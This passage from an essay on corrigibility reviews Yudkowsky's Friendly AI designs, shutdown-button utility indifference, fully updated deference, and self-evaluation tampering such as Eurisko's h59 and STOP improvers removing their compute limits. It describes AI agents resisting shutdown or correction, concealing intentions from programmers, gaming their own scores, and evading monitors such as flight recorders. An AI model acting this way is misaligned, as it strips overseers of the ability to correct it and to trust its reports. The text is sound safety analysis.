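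*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a formal test for whether a goal gives an agent an incentive to change that goal. The test uses the agent's present goal to value a future in which the goal has changed, then caps that value at the value of the same situation with the goal intact. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal creates an incentive for tampering. In the original stamp example, keeping the goal is worth 100 and changing it is worth only 3, so the cap has no effect. When the operators threaten to shut the AI down, keeping the goal is worth 0. The cap then lowers the value of changing the goal to 0 as well, which leaves the AI indifferent and shows that the goal was giving it a reason to change.

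### Whether the present goals are worth keeping

Goal preservation is desirable only if the goals are good. Everitt and colleagues expected their realistic agent to resist designers who wanted to correct a mistaken utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) goes further, arguing that such an agent would treat the people who set and enforce its goals as part of the environment, to be shaped like any other part. The 2016 theorem does not prove this claim, because in its model only the agent can change its utility function. But the life-saving AI would reason the same way no matter who proposed the change.

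An AI that learns its values instead of starting with them might still resist changes to them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent with no values would have no motive to do anything, including learn. It has to start with some, and most values would lead it to block further changes. The danger is greater if it learns while working, because its current values then have many chances to influence what it learns. Everitt and colleagues similarly point out that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning.

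Correction may also fail even if the AI leaves its goals alone. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a self-modifying learner as having several components, including the hypotheses it can represent, its rule for updating them and its rule for accepting edits. A change to one of these can keep performance high in the short term while making later feedback less effective. For example, the mail sorter might drop its category for complaints because complaints are rare. It would sort a little faster, but if somebody later told it that it was mishandling complaints, it could not represent the mistake.

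Yudkowsky had noticed in 2001 that goal preservation could be harmful. *Creating Friendly AI* lists subgoals that would help with almost any supergoal, and divides them into those designers should work with, such as curiosity, and those they should avoid. The two to avoid are converting human bodies into computing hardware and "preserving the current supergoal content". He thought protecting the current content would prevent the AI from becoming wiser about ethics and from ever being perfectly Friendly. He wanted the AI to protect the truth or validity of its goals instead, using structures that would let it treat the programmers' version as a first attempt.

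Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* seems to require the opposite. Yudkowsky lists three problems that a Friendly AI project must solve, and the first is to maintain an "abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system", meaning something that stays the same through every change. He calls this problem relatively straightforward in theory, but later work on proofs did not support that view.

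The two documents are compatible if the AI's abstract aim stays fixed while the specific goals it derives from that aim change. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. An AI that aims to give Fred what he wants will choose box B, and would choose a third box if it learned that somebody had moved the diamond there. Its aim stays the same as its choice changes with what it knows. Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should similarly work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agree. The AI's conclusions could then change enormously under the same definition of its goal.

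However, Yudkowsky allowed the process that works out these wishes to rewrite or completely replace itself. Nothing in the original definition would then have to survive except the fact that it had led to its own replacement. A fixed definition can be disastrous. If the invariant is a reward button that people press when the AI pleases them, the AI might fill the solar system with ever larger records of total reward while still following its invariant. He thought the hard part of the project was finding an invariant that would not wipe out humanity.

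Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, reports that most critics of the 2004 proposal thought it infeasible to keep a utility function stable through repeated self-improvement. He agrees but offers no proof. His closest argument is that a superintelligence must be unpredictable, since people would build it to have thoughts they can't have themselves. But unpredictable thoughts do not imply unstable goals. Someone who can't predict a chess program's next move can still be confident that the move will be aimed at winning.

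Cortese's main objections are ethical. He thinks that no single agent should decide humanity's future, and that it is wrong to restrict a self-modifying agent to values chosen by someone else. He proposes instead that a seed AI should treat raising human intelligence to match its own as a necessary step before each round of self-improvement. But the AI would have to keep that subgoal through every rewrite, so the proposal requires the same goal stability he doubts is possible.

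*Corrigibility Transformation* addresses a similar problem, which is that an AI might accept updates to its own goal but build a successor that doesn't. The paper calls a goal recursively corrigible if an AI with that goal accepts updates to it, and if any agents the goal gives the AI a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Recursive corrigibility would have to survive every rewrite, though people could replace everything else such an AI wants.

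## How self-inspection was meant to correct the designers' mistakes

An AI that protects its goals also protects any mistakes in them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to find these mistakes by inspecting itself. He wrote that an ordinary goal system can correct a mistaken subgoal as it learns about the world, and that a seed AI can also correct its source code. A Friendly AI would also have to correct its supergoals, the structure of its goal system and the philosophy behind both. If that worked, it would hardly matter which team built the AI. The team would decide only whether to make the AI Friendly, and every team that chose to do so would end up with the same AI.

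In his illustration, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and when he protests, it answers that changing its goals would mean fewer copies. He tries again with an AI whose highest goal is his satisfaction with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain. Another version accepts his correction because it understands that its goals were supposed to come from what he meant, but by then it has already converted the American Midwest. The last version suspects a misunderstanding and checks with him first, since a ten-second delay does far less harm than destroying the Midwest by accident.

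The design has three parts, which Yudkowsky named external reference semantics, shaper/anchor semantics and causal validity semantics. Each has the AI look further back into the origins of its goals, from what the programmers wrote, to why they wrote it, to everything that made the AI what it is. To see how they differ, suppose that the mail sorter is now a seed AI whose goals include getting complaints answered within 3 days, or within 30 days if they are handwritten, and that the 30 is a mistake.

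### Goals as guesses about the right goals

An AI that resists every change to its supergoals treats them as correct by definition. Under external reference semantics, the AI instead treats its written supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself. Changing its description of "Friendliness" does not change what the word refers to, just as changing its belief about the sky's colour does not change the sky. The present description may be wrong, and what the programmers type is evidence about what Friendliness is.

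Yudkowsky worked through the strength of this evidence with 100,000 possible worlds. The AI starts out 90 per cent confident that some action is Friendly, and it expects the programmers to react as follows:

| | They approve | They object | They say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| The action is unfriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmers approve, the AI's confidence that the action is friendly rises to 72,000 ÷ 72,100, or 99.86 per cent. If they object, it becomes 99.9 per cent confident that the action is unfriendly, even though it initially believed the opposite. If they say nothing, its confidence that the action is friendly rises to about 95 per cent, because programmers are more likely to comment on something bad.

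Suppose the mail sorter's 30 is a typing error for 3, and the programmer corrects it. A sorter with fixed goals would treat the correction as an attempt to make it do the wrong thing, while one with external reference semantics would treat it as better evidence about what it should have been doing.

The AI does not need a separate goal of obeying corrections. If it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly after asking the programmers and a 50 per cent chance otherwise, it has a reason to ask, whatever the right answer is. For most decisions, doubt about its goals does not change what the AI chooses, because the doubt lowers the value of every option equally. The doubt matters when an action would cut the AI off from further evidence. For example, an AI that disabled the programmers' keyboard would lose the chance to learn about the part of Friendliness that it had wrong.

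Attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough to achieve this. Yudkowsky warned that a careless version would be equivalent to a system with several goals whose strengths are turned up or down by certain signals. The signals would then become the real goals. The mail sorter might find that it could raise its score by getting the programmer to type "well done", whether or not he meant it.

### The reasons behind the programmers' judgements

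A typing error is harder to catch when the programmers haven't noticed it. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic-control AI whose programmers give it a separate instruction for each of several thousand vehicles. Each instruction is to get the vehicle to its destination at 40 miles an hour, except that for vehicle 4,145 the speed was typed as 39. The AI has some reason to suspect a mistake if it thinks the instructions have a common cause, such as a general rule in the programmers' minds, but not if it treats each instruction as an independent fact.

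In shaper/anchor semantics, a "shaper" is anything that influences what the programmers believe the goals should be, from a principle such as moral equality to the human habit of expecting a cause for everything. The AI learns the shapers as well as the goals they produce, so that it can predict the programmers' answers and correct their mistakes. One shaper can also give a reason to trust or distrust another. For example, most people who discover that one of their moral opinions rests on a factual error, or on an excuse they made up afterwards, will think worse of the opinion.

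Yudkowsky described how the AI would correct a programmer's moral mistake. The programmer says that A is moral. The AI works out that he says this because he holds principle B and believes C, which is false. It keeps B, replaces C with the truth, D, and derives a new conclusion, E.

Suppose the mail sorter's programmer did mean to type 30. He explains that complaints should wait in proportion to how long they take to read, and that handwritten ones take ten times as long. The sorter times some and finds no difference. If it keeps his principle but corrects his factual error, handwritten complaints wait 3 days like the rest. But perhaps he finds people who write by hand tiresome and would be ashamed to admit it. Under external reference semantics, the sorter would treat his sincere "30" as good evidence. Shaper/anchor semantics lets it trace the number to an influence he would reject.

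An "anchor" marks a judgement whose causes the AI does not fully know. A programmer might feel sure that the sorter should never open letters marked "private" but have only a poor reason for the rule. If that reason turns out to be wrong, the anchor makes the sorter look for a better one before it drops the rule. Yudkowsky warned programmers not to put anchors on everything they were nervous about, because the AI would correctly infer that the anchors came from nervousness. If it had grounds to think the nervousness was misplaced, it would then discount all the anchors at once.

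The shapers are not themselves goals. If the programmers' shapers include moral symmetry, the pressure to justify treating one person differently from another, the AI doesn't try to make the universe symmetrical. It also gains nothing by altering the programmers' brains, because the shapers that matter are the ones that led to its present goals.

Yudkowsky hoped that self-inspection would make an AI largely independent of whoever programmed it. People asked to justify a moral opinion tend to appeal to things their listeners also accept, so the further an AI traces these justifications, the more common ground it should find. If two people each taught such an AI, the two AIs' philosophies would be much closer to each other than the teachers' were. He accepted that many of the justifications would be rationalisations, but thought they would still lead towards what people share.

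This is an optimistic reading of moral argument. Two people may both appeal to fairness because it persuades, but mean different things by it. An AI that recorded their justifications would find that they used the same word, and would still have to choose between the meanings. The method also requires the AI to be capable enough to learn from these justifications. Yudkowsky thought that a young AI's guesses about moral philosophy might be useless, or right only by coincidence, and he worried that an AI might become able to improve itself very quickly before this part of its design became useful.

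### The whole causal history

Both methods can fail if the programmers built them badly. Suppose the code that records corrections to the mail sorter's goals has a bug that discards any correction arriving after the first week. If the programmer types "3 days, not 30" in the second week, the sorter's goals won't change, even if he fully explains the correction.

Causal validity semantics is meant to catch this kind of error. The AI treats its whole present state, including its code, as the result of a chain of causes, and checks whether each link was a good reason for the AI to be the way it is. The sorter would find that its code discards late corrections, and that the programmers wrote the code so that corrections would count. Since the programmers didn't intend the bug, the sorter has grounds to repair it and retrieve the corrections it missed. A wiki summary by Alex_Altair, also titled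 *Creating Friendly AI*, describes the aim as recovering from an error hidden in the idea of shaper/anchor semantics itself, or in the basic architecture of the goal system.

Yudkowsky traced the chain of causes behind the AI's goals past the programmers, through human evolution and the formation of the Earth, to the Big Bang. In purely physical terms, a programmer's considered principle and his typing mistake are both just events that had effects. The AI can therefore use this history to learn where a goal came from, but it needs some standard of its own to decide which causes were good.

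In a June 2002 message, Yudkowsky showed how he expected programmers to teach such a standard. He imagined a programmer talking with an AI called Aileen about programmers who watched in horror as their AIs misunderstood "love". The programmer explains that horror is a sign of a design mistake but not proof of one, since a selfish team might be horrified to find that its AI had become altruistic and would not make them kings of the world. When Aileen asks how the two cases differ, the programmer answers that the selfish team would change their minds if they became more intelligent, while the team whose AI misunderstood them would not.

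Aileen then asks what to do if greater intelligence made everybody selfish. The programmer, with great hesitation, tells it to respect all six billion people equally anyway, and thinks it should probably value people not yet born as well. So the test of what people would think if they were cleverer is not the final authority either, because it depends on another moral judgement by the same fallible programmer, which Aileen must also treat as evidence.

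### Safeguards that the AI agrees to

An AI may take years to become capable of all this, and it could do harm in the meantime. Yudkowsky's proposed safeguards for this period depend on an agreement between the AI and its programmers, which he called "unity of will".

Correcting the designers' mistakes through self-inspection depends on the AI thinking about itself in the third person. If John tells Sally that his philosophy is "look out for John", Sally hears advice to look out for Sally. But two people assessing whether a third person is trustworthy can expect to reach roughly the same answer. A young Friendly AI assessing another AI of the same design would notice that it was new and untested and recommend precautions. It should recommend the same precautions for itself, since it has no special attachment to its own power.

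Suppose a safeguard reduces a Friendly AI's useful work by 1 point but saves 1,000 points if the AI's goals have gone wrong. If the AI puts the chance that they have at 1 per cent, it expects the safeguard to save 10 points and will agree to it. If it puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, it expects to save only a tenth of a point and will object. Its consent depends on how reliable it thinks it is, and an AI with a hidden fault may well think it is very reliable. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a young AI to accept the programmers' estimate of its reliability, provided that they were honest and were better judges than the AI. If it disagreed, it should argue as hard as it could and then usually give way, because it could undo most of their mistakes later.

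#### The transparency injunction

One precaution is a rule that the AI must never hide its actions or thoughts from the programmers. They find faults by observing the AI and comparing its idea of Friendliness with their own, then correct the differences. An AI that wants these corrections would harm itself by misleading the programmers.

Yudkowsky admitted that concealment would sometimes be the Friendly choice, for instance if the programmers were about to make a disastrous change by mistake. His argument for forbidding it anyway is statistical. Imagine 100,000 possible futures. In 1,000 of them the AI's goals have gone wrong, and in 900 of those it decides to hide something. In another 9 the AI is sound, the programmers are making a terrible mistake, and the AI rightly decides to hide something. Of the 909 future versions that think concealment is justified, 99 per cent are broken. The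 present AI can see this even though each of those versions would find its own reasoning convincing. It should therefore want a safeguard that blocks every attempt at concealment, even when its future self feels sure.

The rule has little effect once the AI's goals have failed, because by then the AI probably doesn't care about it. Yudkowsky conceded this, and he also conceded that an AI still Friendly enough to follow the rule may not need it. The rule is mainly useful for giving an AI whose goals are still sound a reason to help build protections that a later, broken version can't defeat.

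#### The flight recorder

The most thorough protection of this kind is a "flight recorder", a tamper-proof store of every input to the computer, with its exact timing. If the computer is fully deterministic, engineers can use this record to reconstruct the AI's complete state at any past moment.

A recorder would make it much harder for an AI to keep secrets. Without one, an AI that turned against its makers would only need to hide its intentions before anybody noticed, and could improve the disguise as the programmers' tools improved. If there were a recording, somebody could search it years later for the moment when the AI first thought of hiding, so the disguise would have to defeat every tool that anyone might ever invent.

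A complete check requires as much computing as the AI has used in its entire history. The recorder has to run from the first version of the AI that can read its own code, and the people who examine the records need tools that no AI helped to write. Yudkowsky thought that only very rich projects could afford a complete check, and that it would do far more to relieve anxiety than to reduce risk.

He proposed a "poor man's flight recorder" for everybody else. The AI and the programmers would together build a subsystem that summarises the AI's thoughts in readable form and writes them where the AI can't alter them. This can expose concealment only if the AI's intention to conceal appears in the summary, a person can recognise it, and the summary is stored before the concealment begins. The experiments in which language models misdescribed their own arithmetic give reason to doubt that a summary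 will always show what matters.

#### Wisdom tournaments

These precautions deal with problems that the programmers foresaw. To prepare an AI for the rest, Yudkowsky suggested "wisdom tournaments", in which it works out how it would have handled a known problem if nobody had prepared it. For example, an AI that has causal validity semantics might work out how it would have handled a problem that requires them when it had only shapers and anchors. If it would have failed, it looks for a general method that would have prevented the failure and that it could plausibly have had at the time. It can't just add the right answer in hindsight. More severe tournaments would add false information, random damage and even "an instinct to kill and destroy".

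The obvious way to run such a test, altering a copy of the AI and seeing what it does, would deliberately create a hostile AI. Yudkowsky thought this vastly unsafe, because confining the copy in a restricted program puts only one small barrier in its way. He wasn't sure how to solve the problem. His best idea was a "shadowself" that the real AI would imagine thought by thought, so that it could see every thought and stop the shadowself if it started planning to escape. He wanted one layer of protection that could handle trouble twice as bad as anybody expected, and another that could handle trouble ten times as bad. If the weaker layer ever failed, he thought the AI should probably give up tournaments for good.

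By 2002 Yudkowsky was willing to have programmers test a copy of the AI to destruction on dedicated, secure hardware, at least early on. A more mature AI might refuse to let them switch off most of its Friendliness, and would then have to run the tests in its imagination.

### When the fault is in the judge

All of this depends on the AI recognising its own faults. Suppose the mail sorter's bug is in the routine that decides what counts as a good reason, which accepts any reason that shortens the queue. The sorter examines the 30-day rule, finds that it shortens the queue, and approves it. It then examines the routine and approves that too, even if it is completely honest and has full access to its code.

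Yudkowsky conceded that some of this circularity might be irreducible, but he thought the system would at least have no reason to judge itself leniently, because it would lack the human wish to be right. Lacking that wish doesn't fix the biased routine, because its errors come from strictly applying a wrong standard. He also accepted that the AI has to start with some correct content, including a preference for altruism and a distrust of rationalisation. Once the designers have supplied that content, self-inspection can build on it to correct other errors.

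The AI's trust in its programmers is also circular, since it begins by believing them because they told it they were reliable. Yudkowsky argued that there is nothing wrong with this if they are reliable. If they make 100 statements with 95 per cent confidence and about 95 prove true, their claim to be reliable was correct despite being circular. But the circularity limits how far the AI can trust them. If it learns enough about human nature to see a 0.2 per cent chance that they are deluded about their own reliability, their assurances cannot raise its confidence in anything they say above 99.8 per cent.

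An honest mistake does limited damage to the AI's trust in its programmers, because a programmer who is wrong about one question may still be right about how to detect errors. A deliberate lie does much more damage, because an AI that catches its programmers lying about something basic to its goals has to suspect everything they gave it, including the methods it would use to check. Yudkowsky called this a philosophical crisis. He hoped that tournaments, causal validity semantics and greater intelligence would get the AI through such a crisis, but he offered no proof that they would.

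The best protection against a faulty check is to have several. In 2002 Yudkowsky said that his book had probably underemphasised redundancy, meaning that the AI should have many independent ways of reaching the same moral conclusion. If three checks each miss a fault one time in ten and fail independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if one programmer's misunderstanding shaped all three, they may all miss it one time in ten, and a small team with a shared philosophy is likely to produce such checks.

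Aileen, the AI in the imaginary conversation, raises nearly the same difficulty. It can store the advice that horrified programmers are usually right, but it expects its foundations to override that advice exactly when it is needed. The programmer eventually answers that deferring to mistaken programmers is probably recoverable, but defying correct ones is not. Aileen accepts this argument, but whether a real AI would accept it depends on whether its foundations give the argument any weight.

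### When the AI has nothing left to learn

External reference semantics gives an AI a reason to accept correction as long as the programmers know something it doesn't, but that reason weakens as the AI learns. MIRI later raised this objection, under the name "fully updated deference", against Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, which also proposed building AIs that are uncertain about human preferences. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure of the colour and will listen to people about it, but it has no doubt that it should make paperclips.

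The problem can arise before the AI has learned anything. Suppose it thinks that one of three goals is right, each equally likely. It would score 100 by pursuing the right goal and 0 by pursuing either of the others. People know which goal is right but are less capable, and would score 70 if they switched the AI off and did the work themselves.

| What the AI does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guesses now and acts | 33 |
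| Lets people switch it off | 70 |
| Watches people until it knows the goal, then acts | 100 |

If the AI had only the top two options, it would let people switch it off. Because it can also watch and learn, it prefers to stay on. If the programmers left the right goal off the list, the AI will still calculate a value of 100 for learning which of its three goals best fits people's behaviour and pursuing that one, even as people see it getting everything wrong and try to switch it off.

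People need a safeguard that lets them correct the AI only if its method of learning what they want is unsound, so the safeguard has to work in that case. If the method is sound, an AI that has learned what people want needs no more correcting, and it would be foolish to make it obey people who know less than it does about their own wishes. Preventing the AI from ever learning which goal is right does not solve the problem, because it will weigh the candidate goals by their probabilities and pursue the mixture, which is also a fixed goal.

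A more modest defence is that uncertainty keeps an AI cooperative for a while, which gives people time to find mistakes. Yudkowsky always intended the deference to end. Aileen is told to expect the bias towards the programmers to break down eventually, and to let it last a little longer than seems right. But the AI has to judge when it is mature enough to stop deferring, and a faulty AI could decide this too early.

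In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2015) trace the problem to mistakes in how the AI is meant to find out what is right. They imagine an AI designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The AI would be keen to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anybody who tried to stop it drugging them. Yudkowsky had seen this danger in 2001, when he described much the same case, the rewired brain, in *Creating Friendly AI*. His answer was that an AI with causal validity semantics could question its method of learning as well as the results. However, it would need some way of judging other methods, and if that is wrong too, the AI could misjudge which method to adopt.

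### Building an agent that accepts being switched off

Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

They reject penalties for deception as a solution. An AI that wants to mislead its makers will look for a way to do so that the penalty doesn't cover, and they consider a design that runs such a search flawed even if the search is sure to fail. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

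"Corrigibility" describes an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, sees whether the programmers press the button, and then acts again. The programmers give it one utility function, N, for normal work and another, S, for shutting down properly. If the agent expects more utility when the button isn't pressed, it has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If it expects more when the button is pressed, it has a reason to get it pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

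The remedy they test comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who began with a person holding a detonator in case an AI defects. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so he wanted an AI that didn't care whether the explosion happened. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives S plus a correction:

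f(a) = E[N | not pressed; a] − E[S | pressed; a]

Here E[N | not pressed; a] is the value of N that the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button, and the other term is the value of S it expects if somebody does. The correction makes the two cases equally good, so the agent will not give up any expected value to change the chance of a press. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down.

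Unfortunately, the agent has also stopped caring whether its successors can be shut down. Suppose it can rewrite itself in two ways:

| | N if not pressed | S if pressed | Correction | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version obeys the button | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| New version ignores the button | 101 | −1,000 | 1,101 | 101 |

The agent chooses the version that ignores the button because it gains one point by doing so, and the correction fully offsets any loss in S. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds generally, and conclude that such an agent would not accept the slightest inconvenience to keep its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its source code. This defeats the purpose of the correction in a seed AI, which rewrites itself all the time.

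The agent also behaves as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays up only on heads. The agent's expected score then rises to 10, although the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

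Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might correct this superstition. They were less hopeful about the successors. An agent that behaves exactly as N requires until somebody presses the button can't also make sacrifices to keep the button working, so designers have to say how much it should sacrifice. An agent told to sacrifice anything may spend all its resources repeatedly checking that it can be shut down.

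### Yudkowsky's later judgements

A year after *Creating Friendly AI* came out, a correspondent asked Yudkowsky which assumptions his theory depended on. He answered that he had tried to design a strategy that would always work, and that he was tentatively ready to call it "structurally inescapable". He reasoned that the AI would model him as a fallible programmer, so anything he could imagine going wrong should look wrong to the AI too. He said he had fixed every flaw he knew of, and he thought two years without finding another was a fairly good record.

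The weak point in this is the phrase "anything I can imagine", because the design was supposed to handle mistakes that its makers couldn't imagine. Yudkowsky's failure to think of any is poor evidence about those. In 2004 he presented *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as an update to one part of the theory, not as a retraction of the rest.

The 2015 paper is much less confident. It doesn't discuss the 2001 design by name, but it rejects the idea that uncertainty about goals is enough to make an AI correctable. Soares and colleagues wrote that an AI would ideally understand that it may be flawed, which causal validity semantics was meant to provide, but that researchers were "not even close" to being able to formalise such an agent. They also thought that failing to produce corrigible agents was reason enough to abandon a whole project or approach, and by that standard the 2001 design was not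 ready to build.

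## Systems that tamper with their own evaluation

A self-modifying system needs a way to tell whether a change to itself was an improvement. Usually a program computes a score from a record of what the system did. The program and the record are both files, and a system that can edit either can raise its score without getting better at its task.

Suppose the mail sorter gets a point for every letter that reaches the right person, and logs which of its rules routed each letter so that it can use the successful rules more often. One rule might add its own name to the log whenever another rule succeeds. The sorter would then come to depend on a rule that does nothing useful, even though no part of it had cheating as a goal. A different sorter, whose goal is the score itself, might write a million into the file that stores the score. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which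 rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send current into their brains through implanted wires.

A system can also earn a high score for bad work without editing anything. If the programmers score the sorter by how empty its tray is, it can score well by throwing letters away. The scoring works as written, but the programmers specified the wrong goal. Protecting the log and the score file would stop the rule that gets false credit, but it would not stop the sorter from throwing letters away.

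### Eurisko and heuristic h59

Eurisko, which Yudkowsky considered the nearest precedent for a seed AI, had this problem more than forty years ago. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains that the program stored its knowledge as "units", records with named entries. One unit might describe a mathematical function and another a weapon in a war game. Each heuristic was also a unit, so heuristics could examine and rewrite one another.

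Units had a worth between 0 and 1,000, which depended on how useful they had been to the program. A unit gained worth if it took little memory and computing time, or if Eurisko's attempts to modify it and draw analogies from it produced useful results. Eurisko once spent some time comparing a weapon called the energy gun with other weapons and learned nothing, so it lowered that unit's worth from 500 to 400. When several heuristics applied to a task, Eurisko preferred the one with the highest worth, other things being equal, so a high worth made a heuristic more likely to get computing time in the future.

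One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, h59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not at first see what was so good about it, but then found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Eurisko had produced a rule, h59, that claimed credit, and the scoring system rewarded the claims, though nothing in h59 represented a wish for a high score. This was difficult to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards the programmers might add. Lenat eventually took away part of the access that defines a seed AI by preventing the heuristics from changing a small part of the program, which he called a "meta-level".

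A second fault arose during what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", when Eurisko produced the heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that the program deleted, which ended the problem. If Eurisko had worked through its heuristics in a different order, it might have lost much of what it had learned. The heuristic was a bad judgement but, unlike h59, it gained nothing from its effect on the evaluation.

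Eurisko also exploited badly written rules. Its fleets for the war game Traveller won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit removed only one person and did not weaken the ship. Lenat acknowledged that most of the program's discoveries were loopholes with little application to real navies. But Eurisko had not altered the rules or the result, and Lenat wanted to win the tournament. The designs would have been a failure if he had wanted to learn about naval warfare.

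Eurisko had less control over its own evaluation than these stories might suggest. During the fleet project, Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of running time, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the victory. He also reported that Eurisko's attempts to modify its own control code had always caused bugs. Eurisko shows that a weak self-modifying program can corrupt its own scoring, but Lenat was checking its work and could find and repair the corruption.

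### Goal content and goal representation

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* calls the problem of a self-modifying system damaging or exploiting its own goals "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". It also describes what should eventually replace Lenat's protected layer.

He attributed the problem to Eurisko's lack of foresight, since it changed its code without first predicting the effects. A moderately mature AI, he argued, would predict that a heuristic like h59 would waste its time and interfere with its goals, and would therefore judge the change to be bad. On this view, h59 was an unintended error, and the remedy is to make the AI look far enough ahead to catch such errors.

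Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat any edit that refers directly to its goal system as possibly harmful, and leave the goal system alone until it can predict the consequences. This has the same effect as Lenat's protected code, but the ban rests on the AI's knowledge, supplied by the programmers, that such edits are very likely to do harm. As the AI learns what each part of its goal system is for, it can predict the effects of particular edits, and the ban relaxes for the harmless ones, whereas protected code would go on blocking both good and bad edits.

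An AI's goals can give it a reason to protect those goals without the reasoning being circular. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be circular for somebody to justify caring about hamburgers by saying that he would own fewer of them if he stopped caring. But he argued that he could soundly refuse an operation to damage his frontal lobes because he valued his intelligence, even though his frontal lobes helped him reach that decision. The distinction is between a goal's content, which is what the AI wants, and its representation, which is the data in memory that records it. The representation is meant to lead the AI to actions that achieve the content, so the AI can want its representations to be accurate in the same way that it wants its other parts to work.

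For example, suppose the mail sorter's goal is to get complaints answered. A complaint has a 90 per cent chance of being answered if the sorter forwards it to the manager, and a 95 per cent chance if it goes to the complaints desk. If the sorter changes its stored figure for the manager to 100 per cent, it will send every complaint to the manager, and 90 out of every 100 will be answered instead of 95. The edit promotes the subgoal of forwarding complaints to the manager at the expense of the goal that subgoal was meant to serve, so a sorter that predicts this result has no reason to make the edit.

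Yudkowsky stressed that subgoals cannot promote themselves. In his design, a higher-level process chooses every action, including every self-modification, by its predicted effect on the supergoals. Eurisko instead chose between heuristics using the worth that h59 had inflated. An AI could avoid this by ignoring stored values and predicting everything afresh, but that would take too much computing power, which is why it has subgoals at all. It would have to trust stored values most of the time and check enough of them to find the false ones.

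### When the score is the goal

Yudkowsky's argument requires the AI to want something other than the number in its memory. Suppose a mail sorter can either do its work or edit its score, with these results:

| | Letters delivered | Number in the score file |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the mail | 100 | 100 |
| Edits the score file | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A sorter whose goal is to get letters delivered will sort the mail, but one whose goal is a large number in the file will edit the file. The edit is not a mistake by the sorter's own standard, because the number is the content of its goal. Yudkowsky's distinction therefore gives it no reason to keep the number accurate. The hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which sets its own utility function to the maximum, is a mathematical version of the same case.

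More foresight would have saved Eurisko from h59, but it makes a score-seeking system more dangerous. The better such a system is at predicting the results of an edit, the more clearly it will see that editing its score serves its goal. Its programmers can tell it that editing the score file is harmful, but this will not restrain it for long, because the claim is false by the standard of its goal and the system will discover this as it learns. Yudkowsky's analysis is therefore a good reason not to build an AI whose goal is its score, but it does not show how to fix one that already has that goal.

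A sorter whose goal is to get letters delivered can be hard to distinguish from one whose goal is a high score, because both will sort carefully as long as neither can access the score file. An edited score doesn't prove wireheading either, since h59 raised its own worth without having any goal. To tell which kind of system it is, someone would have to know what the system predicted and why it chose the edit.

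### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Most recent self-modifying systems leave the language model unchanged and rewrite the ordinary program that calls it. In an early example, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short "improver" that takes a program, prompts the model for better versions, scores them and returns the best. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new improver by how well it improved solutions to other problems. Most of their tests used OpenAI's GPT-4.

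With GPT-4, results improved over the first few rounds. An improver developed on one kind of puzzle also outperformed the original on five others, and the score on one type of logic problem rose from 21 to 75 per cent. With the weaker GPT-3.5, performance usually fell because the model's rewrites tended to damage the improver.

In one early test, the system reported an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent. The researchers had written their scoring formula for answers in a particular arrangement, and one program returned them in a different one. For example, a formula that compares each of 20 answers with all 20 correct ones makes 400 comparisons. If half match, it counts 200 correct answers to 20 questions, or 1,000 per cent. The researchers had specified the goal badly, because their formula did not reject malformed answers, and the system had not edited the formula.

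The system came closer to tampering in how it handled its limits. Zelikman and colleagues restricted how often an improver could call the model and the scoring function. When they did not strictly enforce these limits, most programs stayed within them at first, but those that exceeded them scored better, so the improver favoured those programs. Some rewrites removed the written limits altogether, supposedly to simplify the code.

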